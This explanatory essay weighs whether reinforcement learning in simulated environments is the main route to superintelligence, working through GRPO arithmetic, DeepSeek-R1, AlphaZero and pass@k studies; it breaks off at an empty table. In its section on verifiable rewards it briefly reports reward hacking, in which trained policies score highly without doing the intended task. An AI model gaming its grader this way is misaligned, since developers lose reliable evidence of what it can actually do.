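# Is Reinforcement Learning in Simulated Environments the Main Route to Superintelligence?

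## How reasoning models are trained

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and none exists today. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it excels at only one task, and outscoring specialists on a single exam is not enough either.

Since late 2024, AI companies have built their strongest language models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of mostly human text. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model then makes many attempts at tasks, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The result is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Some researchers and companies conclude that more RL, over many simulated versions of real tasks, is the main route to superintelligence. How far that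 route can go depends partly on how the training works, much of which is simple arithmetic.

### Pretraining

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it returns a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pretraining sets the parameters by feeding the model passages and adjusting the parameters slightly to give each actual next token a higher probability. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training lowers the average penalty over an enormous amount of text. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a modest case. The team further pretrained a coding model with 7 billion parameters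 on 500 billion tokens. Of these, 56% came from the team's own corpus of mathematical text, 20% from code on GitHub, 10% from scientific papers, 10% from general web pages and 4% from mathematical code.

After pretraining and before any RL, the model is called a base model. It has been trained to predict what the writer of each text wrote next, so pretraining amounts to imitation. The penalty doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or a proof is valid, so if most writers get a puzzle wrong, the model lowers its penalty by predicting the wrong answer. Imitation on this scale still goes well beyond copying, because a good way to predict the last line of a calculation is to do the calculation, and the full body of text contains more knowledge than any one person has. But pretraining pushes the model to match the writers and doesn't reward it for doing better than they did.

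Companies can also train a model to imitate worked solutions that people or other models wrote for this purpose, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The *DeepSeekMath* team used 776,000 such examples. A year later the same company, DeepSeek-AI, hypothesized in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training on human reasoning leaves a model's performance "inherently capped" by the examples and prevents it from finding routes to an answer that people would not take. The team therefore skipped the examples and went straight from the base model to RL.

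### Reinforcement learning and verifiable rewards

RL trains a policy, which is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, and it doesn't require text to imitate. For a language model, the policy is the model, the situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token. If the model has tools, some strings of tokens are commands, and the environment (the setting in which the model acts) carries them out and returns the result. For a mathematics problem, the environment is almost empty because the model only writes. A task is an objective within an environment, together with a grader. An attempt, also called a rollout or an episode, is one complete try at a task, from the prompt to the score. The grader's score is the reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average reward.

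In RL, the training data come from the model's own attempts. Developers can use tasks they don't know how to solve, as long as they can recognise a solution, and an attempt that succeeds by an unusual method earns the same reward as one that uses the standard method. The drawback is that a reward carries little information. RL may give a single number for an attempt that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, whereas pretraining gives a correct answer for every token. The model also has to produce a successful attempt by itself before there is any success to reinforce.

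Before reasoning models, companies used RL on language models mostly to make them helpful and polite. They trained a second neural network, called a reward model, on human judgements of which of two replies was better, then used it to score the language model's replies. A verifiable reward instead comes from an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming contest, it compiles the model's code and runs it on test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had proved vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy found ways to score highly without doing what the task was meant to require. A fixed rule is harder to fool and takes less compute, but it exists only for tasks that a program can check.

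### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI drew public attention to the method on 12 September 2024 with a model named o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company used large-scale RL to train o1 to make better use of its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem. In programming contests, o1 ranked at the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o at the 11th. OpenAI added that such results did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD holder in every respect.

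The announcement did not describe the algorithm, the tasks or the graders. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, infers from the available hints that o1 runs no separate search program. On this reading, RL made the model better at searching within a single chain of thought, where it tries an approach, detects an error and starts again.

DeepSeek published a working method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. It trained R1-Zero from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by RL alone. The reward gave equal weight to getting the correct answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. The prompt asked the model to reason before answering but did not advise it on how to reason. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. This is better evidence about RL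 than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4o with o1, because both R1-Zero scores come from the same model in one training run, while OpenAI did not disclose what else differed between its two models.

R1-Zero's answers also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though the model was not rewarded for length. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model checked earlier steps and switched between approaches more often, and that at one point in training its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly as it went back over its work.

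R1-Zero learned to reason through RL without human demonstrations, but it was awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought, its reasoning was hard to read, and it wrote poorly on open-ended subjects. The team therefore added some imitation back when training R1, the released model. They first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then ran RL with an extra reward for keeping to one language. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the best, and mixed them with material on other subjects. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts this set at about 800,000 samples. After another round of fine-tuning, the team ran a second stage of RL, which included reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer exposure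 risked reward hacking.

By late 2026 the leading reasoning models came from three American companies. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon in late October, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called it the company's strongest model. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). None of them has published a training recipe as full as DeepSeek's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the immediate predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, describes the training much as the company described o1's two years earlier, with RL training the model to produce a long chain of thought in which it tries different strategies and recognises its mistakes.

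Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, rose from 51% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1 and 96% for GPT-6 Astra. RL doesn't account for the whole increase, because the companies improved everything else at the same time. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment, and doesn't estimate each one's share.

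### Group-relative policy optimisation

A reward is only a number, and an algorithm has to turn it into changes in billions of parameters. DeepSeek used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the company had introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The usual choice before that was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an attempt will earn, and then compares the actual reward with the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, which adds heavily to the memory and computation, and it is hard to train well when the grader scores only the end of an attempt. GRPO does without it. The algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same task:

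1. The current model makes several attempts at one task. Because the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, the attempts differ.
2. The grader scores each attempt.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean score from each score, so that above-average attempts come out positive and below-average ones negative.
4. It divides each result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. The outcome is the attempt's advantage: advantage = (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
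5. It adjusts the parameters to make every token in a positive attempt more probable, and every token in a negative attempt less probable, in proportion to the advantage.

Suppose a model makes 8 attempts at a competition problem and 2 reach the right answer. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the mean and each failure is 0.25 below it. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, which is about 0.43. Dividing each distance by the standard deviation gives each success an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The advantages always add up to zero.

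All the tokens in an attempt share its advantage, whether or not they helped. If a successful attempt contains a blunder that the model later repaired, training reinforces both the blunder and the repair. Training on many problems partly corrects this. If the model tested its answer by substituting it back into the equation in both successful attempts but in only one of the six failures, testing receives a total advantage of 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.88, while skipping the test receives five times −0.58, or about −2.9. Over thousands of problems, habits that go with success become more frequent, and the effects of incidental blunders tend to cancel out. The model can therefore learn to check its work without being told that checking is useful, which fits what DeepSeek observed in R1-Zero. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning, though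 this reintroduces a neural grader.

The size of the push depends on how often the model already succeeds:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
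| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in the group |

Training pushes the model most strongly toward a lone success on a hard task and away from a lone failure on an easy one. In the top and bottom rows, every attempt has the same score, so every difference from the mean is zero. (Programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The model learns nothing from such a group, however much computation went into producing it. The training recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops these groups.

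When tasks are hard, many groups contain no successful attempt. If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, a group of 8 will contain no success 92% of the time, and a group of 16 will contain none 85% of the time. If the model never solves the task, larger groups do not help. Training with a pass-or-fail reward therefore works only on tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not all, and as the model improves, its trainers have to keep finding harder ones.

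Two further terms in GRPO keep each adjustment small. The first uses the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the model made the attempt. Once that ratio moves outside a fixed band in the direction set by the advantage, the algorithm stops reinforcing or discouraging the token. With a band of 20%, for example, it stops reinforcing a rewarded token once the token's probability has grown by a fifth, until the model makes fresh attempts. The second term penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. In R1-Zero's training, that penalty had a weight of only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

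Some parts of the formula matter more than others. Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO without the drift penalty, as several large training efforts had done. They also compared scaling the advantage by the group's standard deviation, scaling it by the standard deviation of the whole batch of attempts, and leaving it unscaled. All three performed about equally well. Every version subtracted the group's mean, so most of the benefit appears to come from comparing each attempt with others at the same task.

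R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions in every training step, or 512 attempts per step. Training lasted 10,400 steps, so the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total.

### RL compute and inference compute

The computation for those 5.3 million attempts counts as RL compute, which is the computation a developer uses for reinforcement learning during training. R1-Zero's RL training took 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining. They add that OpenAI's RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3. A developer does this training once for each model, however many people use it.

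Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a question, and its cost recurs with every question. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, or by making several attempts from which a program selects an answer. OpenAI reported that o1 scored 74% on AIME with one attempt per problem, 83% when its answer was the most common of 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. The model's parameters were the same in all three cases, so the gain came entirely from more computation per problem.

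OpenAI found that o1's accuracy improved with more compute in training and with more compute spent on each answer, and the two effects are easy to confuse. RL usually makes a model write more, so a higher score after training partly reflects better habits and partly more computation per answer. After 8,200 steps of training R1-Zero, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and both the accuracy and the length of the answers jumped at that point. R1-Zero's rise from 15.6% to 77.9% therefore reflects both training and longer thinking.

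A longer chain of thought takes more computation because a language model produces one token at a time and runs its whole calculation again for each. A reply with ten times as many tokens needs at least ten times as much computation, and slightly more in practice, because the model also has to take account of all the earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Companies charge more for longer replies. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning effort that users can choose among, from low to max, and users pay by the token.

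The programmer Simon Willison tests new models by asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, Willison (2026) gave GPT-6.2 Astra this request at its three highest levels of effort, and the drawings cost 11.55, 17.70 and 88.71 cents. At the model's price of $40 per million output tokens, this implies roughly 2,900 tokens for the cheapest drawing and 22,000 for the most expensive, which had finer feathers and a red scarf.

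The same effort setting can cost more or less from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra costs a fifth less per token than GPT-6 Astra did. At the "high" setting, its pelican cost 11.55 cents, compared with 18.37 for the older model's, but at "max" it cost 88.71 cents, compared with 63.21. Long reasoning also makes training more expensive, since RL consists largely of making attempts. At R1-Zero's final length limit, a single training step of 512 attempts could require the model to write up to 34 million tokens.

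## The argument that reinforcement learning leads to superintelligence

"Main route" can mean at least three things. RL could be the largest source of further gains, it could be necessary for superintelligence, or it could be sufficient on its own.

Proponents rely on different meanings of "main route". Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, rely only on the claim about gains. Writing for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the AI industry, they put RL on the critical path to better models, but add that Google, Anthropic and xAI also gained a good deal from more pretraining. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, likewise expect RL to bring the next large jump, but doubt that the kind they propose would be enough to automate all work. David Silver, for many years a leading RL researcher at Google DeepMind, has made a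 stronger claim. According to Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, he has argued that RL is necessary because nothing else can produce an AI that surpasses human knowledge. His new company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use no human data at all, which can work only if RL is also sufficient.

### Six premises

Written out in full, the argument has six premises:

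1. RL can take a system past what people have written down.
2. Gains continue as RL compute grows.
3. Developers can build enough environments with trustworthy graders.
4. The skills carry over to work on which the system did not train.
5. Practice in simulation transfers to the world.
6. No other route contributes more or arrives first.

RL can be the largest source of gains all the way to superintelligence only if all six conditions hold. It can be sufficient only if the first five hold without help from any other method, but the sixth doesn't matter, because another route could also be enough. The claim that RL is necessary is mostly about the alternatives, all of which would have to stall without RL. Evidence that RL works well can't establish that, since another method might work too.

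The chance that all six premises are true can be much lower than the chance that any one of them is. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. At 80% each, it would be 26%. But the premises are linked. If skills carry over more widely, developers have to build fewer environments, and a model that adapts quickly to unfamiliar work should also cope better where a simulation differs from the real setting. These links raise the chance that all six premises are true, but it can't exceed the chance that the least likely premise is true.

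### Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining

One version of the argument starts with a model already trained on human text. Barnett and colleagues base it on an analogy with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Before GPT-3, developers usually pretrained a model on general text and then fine-tuned it for each task. GPT-3 was much larger and could often do a new task after a few examples in its prompt, in many cases better than models carefully fine-tuned for it.

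Barnett and colleagues think RL is now where language modelling was before GPT-3. Companies train models on a small number of specialised environments, and the resulting skills break down in situations the models didn't meet in training. They expect the field to move to thousands of varied environments, and a model trained on all of them to pick up unfamiliar tasks quickly. This fits how RL assigns credit. A trick peculiar to one environment earns plenty of reward when a model trains on only a handful, but rarely earns any when it trains on thousands. Habits such as reading the instructions closely or going back to fix an earlier mistake earn reward in nearly every environment.

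Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling RL at Anthropic, made the same comparison in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Models the size of GPT-2 were best at whatever their developers had fine-tuned them for. By the time of GPT-4, a model trained on a wide enough variety of text did better than smaller specialized models. Douglas expected the same shift in RL as companies put more compute into it.

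The analogy is weakest on the supply of training material. GPT-3's training text already existed and needed no grader. Kourabi and Patel point out that no comparable collection exists yet for RL, and people have to build most tasks from scratch. Internet text also covers almost every subject without anyone planning it, while a set of environments covers only what someone chose to build. Barnett and colleagues accept that the environments would have to far exceed anything now available, and they hope to get most of them by having models rebuild existing software.

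Their predictions are also modest. They foresee systems that can complete very complex software projects from a precise specification, but they don't expect those systems to be competent at high-level management or at planning outside software. They describe the method as a bridge to whatever comes next, so an argument for superintelligence based on their essay would also have to explain how to get there from such systems.

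Kourabi and Patel's best evidence is OpenAI's record. By their account, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base model, GPT-4o, so for 18 months its improvements came from training after pretraining, with increasing amounts of RL compute. This doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because the later training also includes fine-tuning on examples, and reasoning models spend more compute on each answer. Google, by contrast, gained more than any other company from scaling up pretraining, according to the same article, and probably spent less than 5% as much compute on the later training of Gemini 2.5 Pro as on its pretraining. So in 2025 a company could make progress by relying mainly on either stage.

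Several of these people have money at stake. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, which makes RL environments, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to build them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies in that business, and they believe that Anthropic, Douglas's employer, buys from more than a dozen. Forecasts of an imminent jump deserve more caution when they come from people who sell the environments, though a financial interest doesn't make an argument wrong.

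### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

Silver's version of the argument leaves out human data and grew out of board games, though AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, first learned by studying human games, according to MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019). It then improved by self-play, in which a program plays against itself and training favours the winning side's moves. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, credit self-play with a gain of about 800 points on the Elo rating scale. A player rated 800 points below an opponent should win about one game in 101.

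The most famous product of this training was move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee. Expert commentators were sure it was a mistake, but it later proved to be key to AlphaGo's victory. Kahn observes that if human graders had scored the moves, as they do chatbots' replies, they might have given this one a low score. Training would then have made it less likely.

DeepMind next trained AlphaGo Zero purely by self-play, without human games. It reached a rating above 5,000, up from about 3,700 for an earlier version. At a gap of 1,300 points, the weaker player is expected to win about one game in 1,800. Human games were therefore not needed to reach this level in Go, but removing them does not account for the whole gain, because DeepMind had also redesigned the neural network and the training algorithm.

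AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its training was a loop:

1. A neural network takes a position and estimates how promising each move is and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses those estimates to look several moves ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network would have picked alone.
3. The program plays complete games against itself in this way.
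4. Training adjusts the network toward the moves that the search chose and the results that the games produced. The improved network makes the next search stronger.

Training involves no human opinion, and chess players have described the resulting style as alien. This is good evidence for premise 1 and, within games, for premise 2. It is weaker evidence for the view, which Kahn attributes to RL purists such as Silver, that superintelligence requires a system to discard human knowledge. AlphaGo, which played Move 37, started by imitating human games, and adding RL was enough to take it past the experts.

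### Learning from experience alone

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver and three colleagues, including the RL pioneer Richard Sutton, generalised from such results to propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argued that an agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward in a rich environment must eventually acquire whatever abilities that environment repeatedly requires. A robot rewarded for gathering food in a crowded city, for example, would need to see, remember where the food was and deal with people, though nobody rewarded it for these directly. The paper applies this reasoning to six areas: knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation and imitation.

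The conclusion depends on the agent being "sufficiently powerful", which the paper does not define precisely, and on the environment requiring the abilities in question. The paper's example of such an environment is the human world. The claim that an artificial environment could require the same abilities is a further step.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the hypothesis into a forecast. They argue that models have used up most of the high-quality human data that could improve them, or soon will, and that this data doesn't contain new theorems, technologies or scientific breakthroughs. AI therefore needs a source of data that improves as the system does. The system's own experience is such a source, because a stronger agent reaches situations that a weaker one never sees. They expect data from experience eventually to dwarf human data. They describe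 agents that learn over months or years in one continuous stream, act directly on computers and instruments, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. The agents' rewards would come from measured consequences, such as a patient's resting heart rate or the strength of a new material, rather than from an expert's opinion of a plan. Experts who judge plans in advance limit what an agent can learn, because it gets no credit for a strategy that they fail to appreciate.

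Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that won a medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. This ratio of a thousand to one supports their forecast about proportions. But because AlphaProof started with human proofs, it resembles AlphaGo more than AlphaZero. DeepSeek's R1, which they also cite, began as a pretrained language model.

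Ineffable Intelligence intends to do without that start. Huang and Lin describe a "superlearner" with no pretraining and no imitation, which learns everything from motor skills to scientific breakthroughs through its own actions "in a world built to teach it". Both are partners at Sequoia, the venture capital firm that co-led the company's first funding round. Their evidence is Silver's record in games. In *on a mission to make first contact with superintelligence*, EQT Ventures, another investor, cites evolution, which produced minds capable of mathematics with no earlier intelligence to copy.

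Investors put $1.1 billion behind the idea in April 2026, when Ineffable raised Europe's largest ever seed round at a valuation of $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (Kahn, 2026). In June, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported that Google, Silver's former employer, would supply the company's computing power. Silver held these views long before there was a company to fund, so the money doesn't explain them, but it does give him and the investors a reason to present the plan at its most promising.

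Sutton, by contrast, thinks the world is far more complex than any simulator. Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* introduces his company, Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and his co-author on the 2025 essay therefore agree that AI should learn from experience, but they appear to disagree about whether simulated environments can provide enough of it.

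The essay gives some support to Sutton's side. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that learned to reason from the human thought of 300 years ago. It would have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms and needed real-world experiments to get further. A simulator written at that time would have had Newton's laws built in, so an agent practicing in it would never have discovered quantum mechanics. An agent can learn things from a simulation that the builders don't know if the builders know the rules but not the consequences, as in Go and mathematics. Huang and Lin hope for a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles, but in a simulated world it could only rediscover the laws that someone had programmed.

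### Why Go suits reinforcement learning

The argument from AlphaZero to superintelligence depends on the rest of intellectual work being enough like Go, and several features make Go unusually easy to learn by trial and error. Its rules are exact and complete, so a program can reproduce the game exactly, and a move that wins in training also wins in a tournament. Each game has a clear winner, which a few lines of code can identify. A developer can cheaply run thousands of copies of the simulator at once and restart any of them instantly, so AlphaZero could make millions of mistakes at no cost beyond the electricity and the chips.

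Self-play also keeps training at a suitable difficulty. A program that plays itself always faces an opponent of exactly its own strength, so it gets the mix of successes and failures it needs to learn, and the difficulty rises automatically as the program improves. A language model being trained to fix software has no such opponent, so its developers have to adjust the difficulty themselves.

Later programs succeeded without some of these advantages. MuZero learned board games without being told the rules, although it practised in an environment that applied them exactly. Other RL systems reached or passed human level at poker and Stratego, where players hide information from one another, and at StarCraft II, a fast video game with a huge choice of actions. So neither hidden information nor complexity rules the method out. According to Silver and Sutton, these successes all relied on a simulator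 with a clear reward signal. They concede that agents of this kind "did not leap the gap" to real, open-ended problems, whose rewards are many and hard to define.

Formal mathematics is close to Go in this respect, because a proof checker has exact rules, gives a definite verdict and takes little computing power to run. Drug development is much less like Go. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that even with AI-assisted design, a new drug needs real trials that nobody can complete overnight. AlphaZero's success is therefore strong evidence about the work that most resembles Go, but weaker evidence the less the work resembles it. It also has little bearing on premise 4, because DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately for each game, and its skill at chess did not help it at Go.

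### The first foothold

Dwarkesh Patel asked Douglas why the systems now closest to general intelligence started by imitating human text, when AlphaZero learned so much from nothing. Douglas replied that a two-player game in which both sides see the whole board is "incredibly friendly to RL algorithms". For real-world tasks that people care about, a system first has to understand something about the world and language, or it will never earn any reward to learn from. Pretraining gives it that understanding, "the first rung" that Douglas said AlphaZero never had.

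Trenton Bricken, Douglas's colleague at Anthropic, said a language model's vocabulary typically has 50,000 tokens. A model that chose tokens at random would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 50,000⁵, or 3 × 10²³, attempts. R1-Zero could learn from a few million attempts because its base model already solved some problems before any RL. Douglas also recalled the learning curves in RL papers from around 2017, which stayed flat for a long time while the agent worked out the basic mechanics of its world, a stage that language models skip.

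DeepMind itself used such a starting point when a game was hard enough. It first trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, to imitate human players, then improved it with RL. Three of Ineffable's six new cofounders worked on AlphaStar.

Ineffable's backers have a possible answer, which is that the superlearner would work up to hard tasks. EQT Ventures describes a system that begins with elementary motor skills and builds up gradually, so each level would prepare it for the next. Self-play works this way in Go. It is an open question whether anyone can design a comparable sequence from moving an arm to doing science, and how much time and computation it would take, given that evolution took billions of years.

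Much intellectual work deals with human languages, laws, customs and institutions, which no agent could work out from first principles because they are accidents of history. A system that has to surpass people at nearly all intellectual work must learn about these from people at some point. Silver and Sutton allow for this by counting human users as part of an agent's environment, so the plan for a system with no human data is stricter than their essay requires.

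Imitation gives an agent a starting point, but Silver and Sutton warn that an agent trained to imitate human thought may also inherit its mistaken assumptions. That is a reason to follow imitation with a lot of learning from consequences, but not much of a reason to skip imitation, since AlphaGo started from human games and still found move 37.

### Easy and hard paths

How much an agent can learn in a simulated environment depends on how common suitable environments are. AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the easy paths hypothesis, many environments would lead an agent to develop general intelligence without much difficulty. Under the hard paths hypothesis, such environments are rare, even among elaborate ones with many separate tasks, and designers will have to get particular features right.

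Ngo separates two properties that an environment needs. General intelligence has to earn more reward there than narrow skill does, and training has to be able to produce it. An environment can have the first property without the second, because training changes a model in small steps, each of which has to improve its score. If the first steps toward general reasoning bring no improvement, while a specialised trick does, training will settle on the trick and may never produce a generally intelligent agent, even if such an agent would get the highest possible score.

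The history of AI somewhat favours the hard paths hypothesis. Researchers expected chess, then Go, then StarCraft to require general intelligence, and each time they got a program that was good at one game. Ngo points out a selection effect that limits human evolution's value as a counterexample. Only creatures that became intelligent can ask how it happened, so they will always find that their own environment was suitable, however rare such environments are. Evolution therefore proves that a path exists but is little evidence of how many there are, which weakens EQT Ventures' appeal to it.

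GPT-3 is the best evidence on the other side. Training it on one simple task, predicting text, produced a surprisingly broad range of abilities. This suggests that human text is an environment with a fairly easy path, at least part of the way, which helps the version of the argument that starts with pretraining. Supporters of that version need environments that extend an already broad system, while Silver needs one that produces breadth from scratch.

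When Ngo first suggested that environments could limit progress, some readers objected that a shortage of environments was not holding the field back, since researchers had never failed to master Go because they lacked a simulator. Ngo replied that the claim was mainly about later decades, and asked whether researchers would know what to train on if they had 10,000 times the compute and algorithms from ten years in the future. The concern has since become practical, because companies now pay outside suppliers to build environments.

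### Can reinforcement learning design its successor?

Samuel Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, found a gap in *Reward is Enough*. *Reward is Enough* argues that reward is enough for six kinds of ability and then concludes that it is enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human intellectual abilities. People can also design reinforcement learning agents, so an AGI should be able to do that too. If reward is enough for AGI, there ought to be an environment that rewards an agent for designing good agents. If no such environment is possible, reward is not enough for at least one human ability.

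Alexander sketches a candidate environment that picks a number k and requires the agent to spend exactly k keystrokes writing the code of a new agent, along with a proof that the code works. A function f then scores the new agent, and the score becomes the first agent's reward. The number of keystrokes is fixed so that the first agent can't get more reward by submitting trivial designs over and over. Without this rule, if a trivial design took 10 keystrokes and scored 1, while a better one took 100 and scored 2, ten trivial designs would score a total of 10 for the same number of keystrokes as the better one.

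The argument then depends on f, which has to measure an agent's general ability. The best-known measure, from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. No program can compute it exactly. Computable approximations exist, but Alexander doubts that training today's agents against them would produce dramatic results. Alexander also complains that *Reward is Enough* offers no measure of what makes an agent "sufficiently powerful".

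AI companies have since found useful but narrower measures. Douglas told Patel that machine learning research is among the easier subjects for RL, once models are capable enough, because changes to the training method have a well-defined goal, which is to lower the model's prediction error. Kahn reports that Junhyuk Oh, who now runs RL at Ineffable, was one of the first researchers to use AI to discover new RL algorithms. So some environments do reward part of the work of designing agents. But they measure performance on chosen tasks, which falls short of the general measure Alexander asked for, and a designer that maximises such a score could produce agents that are good at little else.

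Alexander also considers the reply that RL needn't design its successor directly, because it could help people invent it. He answers that we don't credit the inventor of the sail with discovering America. If that kind of help counted, a word processor would also be enough for AGI.

The same problem of credit makes premise 6 hard to test. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four pathways from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors. RL is not one of the four, but it could play a part in all of them. Suppose models trained by RL do most of the research behind a new method, which then produces a superintelligence. Someone who counts every contribution would call RL the main route, but by Alexander's standard the main route would be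 the new method.

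## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or draw out old ones?

It is also hard to tell how much of a single model's ability comes from pretraining and how much from RL. The base model can already solve some problems, and RL may do little more than make its rare successes common. If so, pretraining limits what the model can do, and extra RL compute only brings it closer to that limit. If RL instead builds abilities that the base model lacked, more training can keep adding to them, as it did for AlphaZero.

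Premise 1 could be true even if there is such a ceiling, because the premise is about what people have written down. A base model's rare successes might include ideas that no person has had. Most experiments test only whether an ability is new to the model.

### Pass@k

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A base model that succeeds 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If RL raises its success rate to 60%, pass@1 rises by 58 percentage points and pass@256 by less than one.

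Because a benchmark score is an average over many problems, a model that solves every problem 10% of the time has the same pass@1, 10%, as a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. But the first model's pass@256 is almost 100%, while the second's is still 10%. So if RL only makes rare successes reliable, it should raise pass@1 and leave pass@256 about the same, but if it lets the model solve problems it could not solve before, it should raise both.

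To estimate pass@k, researchers make at least k attempts, count the successes, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success. If only one of 512 attempts succeeds, the estimate for pass@256 is 50%. Scores at large k therefore depend heavily on a few rare successes.

### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Its mathematics tests used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama model with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to AIME, and k, the number of attempts per problem, went up to 128 on most of them and 1,024 on the hardest.

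The RL-trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its RL-trained counterpart at k = 128. Programming and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, though the starting models in those tests had already had some fine-tuning.

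The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and measured it before RL and after 450 steps:

| Problems | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
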